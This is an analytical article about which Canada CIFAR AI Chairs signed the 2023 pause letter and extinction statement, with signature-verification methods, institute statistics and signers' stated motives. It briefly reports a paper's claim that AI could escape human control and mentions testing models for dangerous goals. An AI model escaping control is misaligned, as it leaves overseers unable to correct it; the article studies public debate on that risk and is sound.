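# Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and the two AI risk letters of 2023: who signed, who objected, and what it shows

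## The chairs, the two letters, and how to match a signature to a chair

Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are AI researchers who hold five-year funding under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the federal government began in 2017. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the chairs program on the government's behalf. Every chair belongs to one of three national institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto, or the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton.

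Two public texts from the spring of 2023 put some of these researchers on record about the dangers of their field. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (the "pause letter"), called for a six-month halt in training the largest AI systems. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the "extinction statement") is a single sentence that places the risk of human extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Some chairs signed one text, some signed both, and others argued in public against the concern behind them. Treating the signatures as a poll of the three institutes first requires knowing who held a chair at the time and what signing each text committed a person to.

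### What a chair is

CIFAR is a nonprofit founded in 1982. Ottawa gave it $125 million to run the first phase of the strategy. According to an evaluation by the federal innovation department, ISED (2022), $86.5 million of that was for the chairs. The chairs were meant to bring researchers to Canada and keep those already there. Of the 105 chairs active at the end of March 2021, ISED counted 55 as recruited and 50 as retained.

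As Davidson (2019) explained in *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80*, one of three institutes (Mila, Vector or Amii) nominates a researcher, international reviewers assess the nomination, and CIFAR approves it. The term is five years and CIFAR can renew it. Brooks (2025) described much the same terms in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

A chair can spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, costs such as travel and publication, and minor equipment. ISED found that 42% of one institute's spending from January 2019 to March 2021 went to students and 40% to the salary supplement. The holder usually has a university post and may also work for a company. For example, CIFAR's current list has Roger Grosse at both the University of Toronto and the AI developer Anthropic. The award goes to a person, so a chair's signature on a letter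 does not count as CIFAR's or an institute's.

The institutes are research centres that work closely with nearby universities, train students and deal with industry. Some of their chairs are based farther away. Amii has chairs in Vancouver, Regina and Ottawa, and Vector has several at the University of British Columbia.

The program grew from 29 chairs in 2018 to 80 at the end of 2019. BetaKit's *CIFAR names eight new AI chairs as part of second phase* (2023) gives a total of 126 for the spring of 2023, including eight people CIFAR had just appointed. Hemmadi's *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2023) dates those appointments to 27 April, about a month after the pause letter and a month before the extinction statement. So there were about 118 chairs when the pause letter came out, if nobody left in between.

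The total number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs was 143 in May 2026, according to both Davidson's *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (2026) and Hemmadi's *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (2026). CIFAR has since appointed six more, according to both HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) and McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. In June, University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* reported that the government plans to increase the total to nearly 200.

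### Two texts that ask for different things

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 and became public the following week. It called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then enforce. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

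The letter gives no measure of "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in. It adds that the pause would affect only a very small number of developers, and would not affect other AI research or products already on sale. An academic on a chair's budget could not have trained a successor to GPT-4, so the pause would have required almost no change in the work of most professors who signed the letter.

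The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023. In 22 words, it says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It sets no threshold or deadline, proposes no policy and obliges nobody to act. The Center for AI Safety kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many of their colleagues shared that concern.

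A person could consistently sign the pause letter and refuse the statement. The letter also cited propaganda, job losses and the power of unelected technology executives, so someone could want a pause for those reasons and still think talk of extinction is overblown. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) noted that "superhuman" AI was not what worried some signatories.

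The opposite choice makes sense as well. A researcher may take extinction seriously and still think that six months is useless, that nobody could enforce the halt, or that some other policy would work better. OpenAI is the clearest case. Nobody from the company had signed the pause letter when Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* appeared, yet its chief executive Sam Altman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its chief technology officer Mira Murati all put their names to the extinction statement. (They also had a commercial reason to avoid the first and no such reason to avoid the second.)

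The pause letter is precisely worded, but a signature on it is only loose evidence of what the signatory believed. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, signed it and later tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. The Future of Life Institute accepted that signatories did not all agree with the letter "a hundred percent". Its staff had written the text after consulting a few experts, including Yoshua Bengio of Mila, and everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. So a chair who signed may have believed a pause was feasible, or may just have wanted to raise the alarm. The extinction statement makes only one claim, which leaves less room for such reservations, but a signature on it also reveals less about what the signatory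 would do.

### From a name to a chair

Matching a signature to a chair takes five checks, in this order:

1. Find the name on the organiser's own list.
2. Check how the organiser verified the signature.
3. Confirm from CIFAR's pages that the person held a chair on the date of signing.
4. Record the institute that CIFAR gives for that person.
5. Look for a public statement in which the person confirms, qualifies or denies the signature.

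Searching the signatory lists for "CIFAR" would miss some chairs. On the extinction statement, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto appears with the title "CIFAR AI Chair", but Bengio, whom ISED identifies as a chair, appears only with his university and Mila. Many other chairs signed under a university title alone. It is safer to start from CIFAR's roll and look up each chair. This also avoids counting famous Canadians who are not chairs. Geoffrey Hinton is listed first on the extinction statement, but ISED describes him as a former CIFAR fellow and advisor, in the same list where it calls Bengio and Richard Sutton current chairs.

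The pause letter is harder to search. Its page gives a total of 31,810 signatures but puts the names behind a separate link, so a saved copy of the page may not include them. The early names survive mainly in copies that readers and journalists reposted, each showing the list at one moment. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) gave a figure of more than 1,800. At about the same time, Vice reported more than 30,000 and said that the institute had stopped displaying new names while it checked them. The gap is most likely due to a backlog, so a chair who is missing from a March copy may well have signed in March.

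Vice reported that impostors had signed the March letter as Altman, as the Chinese president Xi Jinping and as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In the LessWrong thread *FLI open letter*, readers noticed that Xi's entry misspelled "People's Republic" and urged the organisers to check email addresses. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Pirate Wires, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that his staff had removed them and tightened vetting. Altman's name then reappeared on the list. Altman and Gates both later signed the extinction statement, so it is easy to list them by mistake as signatories of both letters.

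The Future of Life Institute says that someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and that malicious signers added names before the checks were ready. Its FAQ of 31 March gives an assurance that the names at the top of the list are genuine, but not the names further down. Today the institute puts every published name through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. It reserves the label "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have publicly declared that they signed. The Center for AI Safety had a simpler rule from the start. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that it confirmed signatories by email or personal contact.

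For someone looking for chairs, namesakes are probably a bigger problem than forged signatures. The known forgeries are of celebrities, and few pranksters would impersonate a linguist at McGill. But CIFAR's roll includes a Mo Chen and a Bang Liu, and in a list of more than 30,000 people, a matching name proves little unless the university matches too. A name that appears only in a first-week copy, without a "verified" label or a public confirmation, is best treated as unconfirmed.

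The hardest part is establishing dates. CIFAR's current list gives each chair's institute and university but no appointment date, so it can't be used to determine who was a chair in 2023. Hadfield signed as a chair but is no longer listed, and David Krueger of Mila is listed without a start date. The dated announcements are better evidence. Davidson's 2019 article lists 34 new chairs, including Timothy O'Donnell, Sheila McIlraith and Chris Maddison, and a five-year term from December 2019 covers both letters.

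Even that is an inference, because some people leave their chairs early. Jakob Foerster and Animesh Garg were in the same group of 34 and are absent from the current list, which has no departure dates either. The eight people appointed in April 2023 need particular care, because an appointee who signed the pause letter in its first week did so before CIFAR had announced the chair, but would have signed the extinction statement on 30 May as a chair.

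The date of signing can also be uncertain. The extinction statement lists two people as co-founders of xAI, a company that Elon Musk announced only in July 2023, so someone must have added or edited those entries after the statement's release on 30 May. A name on the page today therefore does not prove that the person was a signatory on that date. The press release of 30 May confirms this only for the few people it names, including Bengio.

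A chair's university is a poor guide to their institute. Jeff Clune and Danica Sutherland both work at the University of British Columbia, but he belongs to Vector and she belongs to Amii. CIFAR's list sometimes omits the institute. Mathias Lécuyer's entry gives only his university, but the May 2026 announcement lists him under Amii. Of the 22 new chairs in that announcement, 20 went to Amii, two to Vector and none to Mila, so today's list can't be used to work out what share of an institute's chairs signed in 2023. Dividing Amii's 2023 signatures by its current membership would make that share look far lower than it was.

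The search for a public statement matters most for chairs whose names are on neither list. They are non-signatories, which doesn't tell us their opinion. They may never have seen the text, may avoid petitions on principle, or may have signed but still been in the institute's backlog. A decliner is someone who has said publicly that they chose not to sign. Unless they also gave a reason, their view of the risk is still unknown.

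An objector is someone who has argued publicly against either a letter or the concern behind it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, objected to the March letter. He told reporters that a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and did not treat the regulatory problems seriously. Emily Bender, a linguist whose paper the letter cited, rejected the concern behind it, tweeting that the harms she had written about had never come from AI that was too powerful. Neither is a chair, but chairs can differ in the same way. A chair who thought a pause unworkable could consistently object to the March letter and sign the May statement.

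## Which chairs signed each letter

Eleven people who held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the time signed at least one of the two letters. Four signed both, six signed only the extinction statement, and one signed only the pause letter. Seven belong to Vector, four to Mila and none to Amii. A twelfth person, Catherine Régis of Mila, signed the pause letter about a month before CIFAR announced her chair.

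The best list of chairs for 2023 is in CIFAR's *AICan* (2023), an October report on the national strategy that names every chair by institute. It came out five months after the extinction statement, so it could include people who became chairs after the statement, but the headcounts make that unlikely. The same report counts 50 active chairs at Mila and 38 at Vector on 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter made the news. *Canada's AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Sandusky, 2023) names three new chairs at each of those institutes on 27 April. That makes 53 and 41, the same as the number of names under each institute in October. Unless departures cancelled out other arrivals, everyone on the October lists for Mila and Vector except those six new chairs already held a chair in March.

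Older announcements show when some of the chairs were appointed. *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program surges past 100* (Davidson, 2021) lists Dzmitry Bahdanau and David Duvenaud in that year's cohort. *Nine McGill researchers selected in newest round of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (McGill Reporter) pictures Timothy O'Donnell among the university's appointees.

The pause-letter names come from *List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blog post that reproduces 1,377 entries. That number falls between the press counts of 29 and 31 March, so the copy was probably made between those dates. The Center for AI Safety's page for the extinction statement was archived on 31 May 2023, the day after the release, and already listed all ten chairs.

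In the table, "listed" means that the name is on the early copy of the pause letter but there is no known public confirmation that the person signed. "Not found" means that no signature was found, though the person may still have signed.

| Name | Institute | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Evidence of chair status in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | Confirmed | Signed | ISED called him a current chair in 2022; on CIFAR's 2023 roll |
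| Timothy O'Donnell | Mila | Listed | Signed | Appointed December 2019 for five years; on the 2023 roll |
| Foutse Khomh | Mila | Listed | Signed | On the 2023 roll; gave the title on both texts |
| Dzmitry Bahdanau | Mila | Listed | Not found | In the 2021 cohort named by Davidson; on the 2023 roll |
| Gillian Hadfield | Vector | Listed | Signed | On the 2023 roll; gave the title on the extinction statement |
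| Sheila McIlraith | Vector | Not found | Signed | Appointed December 2019 for five years; on the 2023 roll |
| Roger Grosse | Vector | Not found | Signed | Appointed 2017–18; Sandusky reports his renewal in April 2023 |
| David Duvenaud | Vector | Not found | Signed | In the 2021 cohort; on the 2023 roll |
| Daniel Roy | Vector | Not found | Signed | Appointed 2017–18, renewed April 2023; gave the title |
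| Chris Maddison | Vector | Not found | Signed | Appointed December 2019 for five years; on the 2023 roll |
| Jeff Clune | Vector | Not found | Signed | On the 2023 roll; gave the title |
| Catherine Régis | Mila | Listed, before her appointment | Not found | Sandusky reports her appointment on 27 April 2023 |

The pause column is less reliable than the extinction column. Bengio's signature is beyond doubt, since he held a press conference about it. Another early copy of the Future of Life Institute's letter, posted to a Google group, also lists Hadfield and O'Donnell. Both copies come from the same web page, so the second shows only that the blogger did not add those two names. There is better evidence for Hadfield, Khomh and O'Donnell, who all signed the more carefully checked extinction statement two months later. A prankster adding fake names to the pause letter would have been unlikely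 to pick people who later signed the statement. The only evidence for Bahdanau and Régis is the blogger's copy.

That copy also includes only 4% of the signatures the letter eventually received. A chair who signed in April would not be on it, so at least five chairs signed the pause letter.

The list of signatories to the extinction letter is more reliable, although the Center for AI Safety's page ends in a "Show More" button, so some names may be missing from view. The list grew considerably after 31 May. The visible additions include several University of Toronto professors but no further chairs, so any chairs who signed seem to have done so at the start.

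### The hard cases

Régis signed as a law professor at the University of Montreal and holder of a Canada Research Chair, which belongs to a different federal program with a similar name. Other signatories at McGill, Manitoba and the University of British Columbia gave the same title. Khomh's entry on the pause letter combines the two names as "Canada CIFAR Research Chair". Given the steps that come before an appointment, Mila had probably already nominated Régis when she signed, but she was not yet a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so the counts below leave her out. She was one by 30 May, but her name is not on the extinction statement.

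Bahdanau is easy to miss for the opposite reason, because his entry reads "ServiceNow Research, Research Lead" and mentions neither McGill nor Mila. CIFAR's 2023 roll gives ServiceNow, a software company, as his second affiliation, so the match is secure. At least five other ServiceNow employees are on the same copy, one of them in the next entry, so he may well have heard of the letter at work rather than through Mila. He still counts as one of Mila's signatories because he held a chair there.

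Four University of Toronto professors who signed the extinction statement, Florian Shkurti, Nisarg Shah, Tegan Maharaj and Chris McIntosh, are not on the 2023 roll of chairs, though they could be mistaken for chairs. McIntosh is the easiest to mistake for one, because he signed as "AI Chair in Medical Imaging" and gave the Vector Institute as an affiliation. An institute can have many affiliated professors who hold no chair, and counting these four would wrongly raise Vector's total from seven to eleven.

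David Krueger signed both texts as an assistant professor at Cambridge. He is not on CIFAR's roll from late 2025 but is on the 2026 roll, at Mila, so he became a chair more than two years after signing. CIFAR named Jakob Foerster a chair in 2019, but by the spring of 2023 he was at Oxford, and he signed both texts from there. He is not on the October 2023 roll. He may have formally held a chair until some point that summer, but his entries don't list one, and the headcounts make it unlikely.

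Geoffrey Hinton is the first signatory of the extinction statement and is not on the early copy of the pause letter. He most likely never held a chair. *AICan* calls him, Bengio and Yann LeCun CIFAR researchers in a passage about their shared Turing Award, but he is not in its list of chairs or in the 2021 and 2023 announcements. ISED describes him as a former fellow and advisor.

### Mila's executives and the institutes as bodies

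Mila's involvement went beyond its chairs. Valérie Pisano, the institute's president and chief executive, is seventh on the early copy of the pause letter, and she also signed the extinction statement. Two other managers are on the pause letter: Benjamin Prud'Homme, who ran a Mila program called AI for Humanity, and Gaétan Marceau Caron, who directed its applied research team. Bengio was Mila's scientific director. Eight students also gave Mila as their affiliation, several in almost consecutive entries. In all, 13 entries on that copy name Mila, and none name Vector or Amii. Nobody on either list gives a management post at those two institutes.

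Mila publicised the pause letter without adopting it as an institution. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* summarises the letter and quotes Bengio at length from the press conference he held with the Future of Life Institute, but it does not state that Mila endorses a pause. A release on PR Newswire (2023), datelined Montreal on 29 March, opens with nearly the same words and invites journalists to a question session, so Mila's communications staff probably helped produce it.

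Only four of Mila's 50 chairs are on that copy of the letter. A reader could still reasonably have taken the letter for Mila's position, because its scientific director is first on the list and its chief executive is seventh.

There is no sign that Vector or Amii took a position on either text. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn "risk of extinction from AI" in public letter* mentions researchers from Vector and Mila among roughly 350 signatories of the extinction statement, but quotes nobody speaking for an institute. It does quote the co-founder of AltaML, who said that nobody at the company had signed because it found the wording alarmist, though it agreed in principle. AltaML is a private firm separate from Amii, though both are in Edmonton.

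### Shares by institute, and Amii's zero

These are the shares, using CIFAR's headcounts for 31 March 2023 and leaving out Régis:

| Institute | Chairs | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | 50 | 4 (8%) | 3 (6%) |
| Vector | 38 | 1 (3%) | 7 (18%) |
| Amii | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 122 | 5 (4%) | 10 (8%) |

The total of 122 is slightly above the roughly 118 implied by CIFAR's April announcement. Part of the difference may be at Amii, which had 34 chairs in the March count and 34 names in October, despite gaining two people in between. Either two others left or the March figure already included the newcomers. The ten signatories are about 8% of the chairs on either total.

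Should anyone be surprised that no Amii chair signed the extinction statement? Suppose that every chair in the country had the same chance of signing, 10 in 122, and decided independently of the others. The chance that all 34 Amii chairs would be missing is then

(1 − 10/122)^34 ≈ 0.055,

or between 5% and 6%. (With only 25 chairs and a rate of 8%, it would be about 12%, so the size of the institute matters.) For the pause letter, with its lower rate of 5 in 122, the same sum gives 24%, which is nothing remarkable.

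Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the three institutes would have no signatories is about 10%. This figure is more relevant than the 5% or 6% for Amii alone, because nobody picked Amii in advance and a zero at Vector or Mila would have attracted as much attention. The Amii figure is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The absence of Amii chairs among the extinction statement's signatories is good evidence that Amii differed from Vector, but very little evidence that it differed from Mila. If Amii's chairs had signed at Mila's rate of 6%, there would still be a 12% chance that none of them signed. At Vector's rate of 18%, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

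Vector's high rate comes almost entirely from the University of Toronto, where 24 of its 38 chairs worked and six of those 24 signed. Of the other 14, only Clune signed, a rate of 7%, which is close to Mila's. In the version of the list archived on 31 May, Grosse, Duvenaud, Roy, Maddison, Shkurti, Clune and two more Toronto professors appear in eight consecutive entries. The organisers may have sorted the names that way, but the list would also look like this if colleagues had passed the statement around.

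This undermines the calculation's most important assumption, that chairs decide independently. If chairs sign because colleagues ask them to, signatures will cluster, and an institute with none is much less surprising. Excluding the University of Toronto shows how much this matters. Four of the remaining 98 chairs signed, about 4%, and at that rate there is about a 24% chance that none of Amii's 34 chairs would sign. But excluding the department with the most signatures after seeing the results makes Amii's lack of signatures look less surprising, so 24% is best read as the upper end of a range that starts at about 5%.

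The calculation also assumes that every chair saw the statement and had a chance to sign it, which is doubtful for Amii. The October roll lists 26 of its 34 chairs at the University of Alberta, yet no chair, other professor or student appears with that affiliation on either the early pause list or the visible extinction list. A whole department may have read the texts and disagreed with them, but it is at least as likely that nobody there was collecting names.

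## Why chairs signed, and what they have done since

Bengio and Hadfield are the only two chairs known to have given their own reasons for signing the pause letter. Bengio wanted to slow a race that had surprised him, and Hadfield wanted a public debate about who controls the technology, though neither was counting on a six-month halt.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio gave his reasons for signing in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, published in April 2023. He wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago", but progress had sped up more than he expected. Chatbots could now pass for people in conversation, and after ChatGPT's release he feared that commercial competition would push companies to give up their habits of openness. Laws take a long time to pass, so he wanted development to slow down and regulation to speed up. He also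 worried about political disinformation and about AI concentrating power in a few people, companies or countries.

In April he called the hope that the companies would slow down "slim", but thought it worth starting a discussion across all of society. Six months after the letter, there had been no pause, but the letter had largely achieved what he wanted from it. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) quotes him calling the public alarm "the correct reaction", praising governments for being open to dialogue and urging them to keep acting swiftly.

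Bengio described the change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a post from later in 2023. Years earlier he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of machines smarter than people. He understood the argument but carried on with his research because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, although OpenAI had probably changed little apart from the scale of training and the data. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might improve such reasoning further. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

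Judging by the same post, he seems to have been most worried about misuse when he signed the pause letter. He had realised that anyone could turn a harmless-looking model to malicious ends with the right prompts or a little extra training, at almost no cost. After reading more about AI safety, he writes, he concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, a concern that fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter.

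The change was mostly in emphasis. His April post already mentioned autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, and in a 2023 interview with The New Yorker Radio Hour he gave both the threat to democracy and a later loss of control as motives for the letter. But in April he also wrote that long-term risks must be weighed against their probability, and that harm to people alive today was much more tangible. By the end of May he had signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

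### Hadfield's reason for signing

Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, explained why she had signed the pause letter on the television program *The Agenda* on 11 May 2023. *Risk and uncertainty*, a summary from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which she directed at the University of Toronto, quotes her as saying, "I signed the letter so that we'd be having this conversation". The Varsity (2023), a student newspaper at the university, also reported that she had signed both letters. These sources confirm her signature on the pause letter, which early copies of the list could not do by themselves. She was also a senior policy adviser at OpenAI at the time, so the letter had a connection to the company even though its staff's names were missing.

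She was blunter in a condensed transcript from the university's Rotman School of Management. She said she signed "not because I think it's essential that we stop progressing", and that she did not believe the world was on a precipice. She objected that private labs were deciding by themselves how to train these systems, when to release them and with what limits. She wanted the public to make those decisions democratically, with help from people outside engineering. As a first step, she proposed a national registry in which companies would give the government basic information about their models. She had also proposed, with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that AI companies buy regulatory services from independent regulators.

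None of this requires a pause. Hadfield also told the program that she was more worried about large numbers of autonomous agents disrupting financial markets and other complex systems than about a "rogue AI" with goals of its own.

The extinction statement came out nineteen days after the broadcast, with her name on it. Her two positions are compatible because the statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction. In the broadcast discussion, she had also approved of what she took to be Hinton's view, that AI systems behave so unpredictably that researchers should study the risk before going further. She may have signed for that reason, though this is a guess.

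### What is known about the others

Grosse has described his concern about powerful AI but has not discussed his signature. On the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse* page, which probably predates the letters, he wrote that no dangerous technology so far had deliberately pursued long-term goals that might conflict with humanity's. He thought machines smarter than people were likely within a few decades and that the only hope was to prepare well in advance. He told University of Toronto Magazine that he had more or less accepted that very powerful AI "would probably end badly for us", but had thought such AI was far away until progress sped up. Both remarks are consistent with the extinction statement, which he signed, but he does not mention a pause in either.

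Duvenaud made his best-known argument in an interview with Wiblin, recorded in August 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is a broader category than extinction. He thinks it could happen even if engineers succeed in making AI systems follow their operators' goals. People would first lose their jobs to AI and then have to compete with it for resources. He described people who live on a state income having to campaign constantly to keep it, while others argue that the same resources could support many more artificial minds. The interview is poor evidence of why he signed in 2023, since it records what he believed two years later.

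The Vector Institute lists "AI Safety & Existential Risk" among Clune's research interests, but he does not seem to have publicly explained why he signed. McIlraith's known remarks are about the field in general. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion*, she says that "AI safety" means different things to different people. It is unclear why Roy, Maddison, Khomh and O'Donnell signed. Any of them may have given reasons in a lecture or on social media.

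### Which reasons support which letter

The reasons chairs have given do not all support both texts, and some support signing a letter without supporting what it asks for.

| Reason | Chairs who have given it | Does it support a pause? | Does it support the extinction statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Bengio, Grosse | Yes, if others use the time to catch up | Indirectly, by bringing any danger closer |
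| Loss of control | Bengio, Grosse | Yes, if safety research can advance in the meantime | Yes, directly |
| Misuse | Bengio | Partly | Only if misuse could threaten everyone |
| Weak institutions | Bengio, Hadfield | Yes, though six months is short for making laws | Weakly |
| Making the subject discussable | Bengio, Hadfield | It supports signing, whatever one thinks of a pause | It supports signing |

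Misuse supports a pause less than it first appears to. Bengio's example was that people could cheaply adapt existing models, and the letter would have left GPT-4 on the market. A pause would only have delayed their access to stronger models. Loss of control is the one reason in the table that strongly supports both texts.

The wish to start a discussion is the hardest motive to interpret, because it would justify signing almost any prominent warning. The Center for AI Safety likewise introduced its statement as a way to "open up discussion". Hadfield's signature on the pause letter is almost no evidence of whether she wanted a pause, and nobody could have known that from the list without her television appearance.

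Her attitude was common among signatories. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails to early signatories of the pause letter and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and people with reservations may have been more likely to reply, so the proportions could be well off. Still, Bengio and Hadfield were clearly not unusual in signing without expecting a pause.

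No chair is known to have explained signing only one of the two texts. The best available explanation comes from Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who never held a chair. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) reports that he signed the pause letter because he was worried about job losses and companies taking people's data. When Tegmark emailed him in late May inviting him to sign the extinction statement too, Brena declined because he thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little scientific basis and found the comparison with pandemics manipulative.

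Bahdanau's name is also on the pause letter only, but that doesn't show that he agreed with Brena. The Future of Life Institute told Brownell that it had contacted "some people" in its network about the second letter, and Bahdanau may not have been one of them.

### The 2023 paper on managing AI risks

Five months after the extinction statement, four of the chairs who had signed it (Bengio, Clune, Hadfield and McIlraith) co-authored a much more detailed paper. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI could cause large-scale social harm, help malicious users and escape human control. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, with acknowledgments that identify all four as CIFAR AI Chairs.

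The paper's main spending proposal is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. The proposal would also apply to CIFAR, which funds the chairs. According to Hemmadi, CIFAR administers $162.2 million under the national strategy, and a third of that is about $54 million.

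The paper calls for regulation that tightens automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability, and for developers to carry the burden of proving their systems safe. It also calls on governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appear. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* reports that a policy supplement to the first version proposed a registry of AI systems, much like the one Hadfield had described in May.

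Clune and McIlraith are not on the early copy of the pause letter, but in this paper they supported giving governments the power to halt AI development, only in response to warning signs. More chairs may therefore have accepted some kind of halt than the pause signatures suggest. However, someone could support a conditional halt and still think an immediate six-month pause was a mistake.

The Vector Institute, which seems to have taken no position on either letter, promoted this paper in *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). Its chief executive, Tony Gaffney, praised the authors' guidance and said their recommendations would be "on the table" at a forum he was attending in South Korea. Roy, by then Vector's research director, called the recommendations "an excellent starting point". Roy was speaking for the institute about his colleagues' work, so his comment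 does little to explain why he had signed a year earlier.

### Bengio's later campaign

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safeguards for AI agents. This follows naturally from his 2023 conclusion that nobody knew how to control them. Duvenaud is also involved. LawZero's *David Duvenaud* lists him with his university post and his chair.

The same year, Bengio signed another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, this one calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and strong public support for doing so. It has no fixed end date, whereas the pause letter had asked for at least six months. According to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton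 join global call*, Bengio wrote beside his signature that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must first work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". So he had not ruled out superintelligence for good.

Bengio is the only chair BetaKit names as a signatory. It also reports that Pisano and many people from Mila and LawZero signed. Some of them may hold chairs, so more than one chair may have signed.

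In October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urges safety-minded staff at the leading labs to quit. But at least four of the ten chairs who signed the extinction statement have worked for or advised a leading AI developer. Goldberg (2026) describes Grosse as dividing his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley, where he works on Anthropic's alignment team. Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested its models for dangerous goals and behaviour; MATS's *David Duvenaud* describes this as a sabbatical in 2023–24. Hadfield had a role at OpenAI, and Clune was advising Google DeepMind when the *Science* paper came out.

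Grosse and Duvenaud could reasonably say that safety research inside a lab is what the extinction statement calls for. Bengio rejects that strategy in his appeal, but this does not show that they were insincere when they signed.

### Clune's company

Clune's recent work is harder to reconcile with the warnings he has signed. In May 2026 Hemmadi reported that Clune had co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup trying to develop AI that improves itself. Investors valued it at US$4 billion in its first funding round. CIFAR renewed Clune's chair the same month.

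The *Science* paper that Clune co-wrote warns that AI can speed up its own progress, and lists the potential to "progress explosively" among the things that set AI apart from other technologies. His company is trying to build self-improving AI. But neither the paper nor the extinction statement tells researchers to avoid such work, and Clune is not known to have signed the pause letter. He may think that self-improving AI is coming anyway and that people worried about the risk should help build it, or he may have become less worried since 2023. A fairer test of whether he has followed the paper's recommendations would be how much of the company's research budget goes to safety, and whether it can show outsiders that its systems are under control.

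## Chairs who objected or declined, and the replies they received

Four people who held chairs in 2023 publicly argued against one of the letters or the concern behind it: Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Joelle Pineau of Mila, and Richard Sutton of Amii. Sutton seems to be the only chair who has publicly said he declined a request to sign. None of the four is a known signatory of either letter.

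| Chair | Institute | The pause | The extinction claim | The attention it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Sridhar | Mila | Took no position in their essay | Possible but extremely unlikely | Should not be a global priority |
| Pineau | Mila | No known position | Sees no realistic mechanism that makes AI domination the likely outcome | Leaves too little room for current harms |
| Sutton | Amii | Refused to sign | Finds no good argument for it, but expects AI to succeed humanity | Calls it an effort to generate fear |

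There is good evidence that they were chairs at the time. CIFAR's *Joelle Pineau* dates her appointment to 2018 and her renewal to 2023. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* calls Sutton a chair in an account of a 2023 conference, and ISED had called him one a year earlier. The byline of their essay identifies Richards and Sridhar as chairs.

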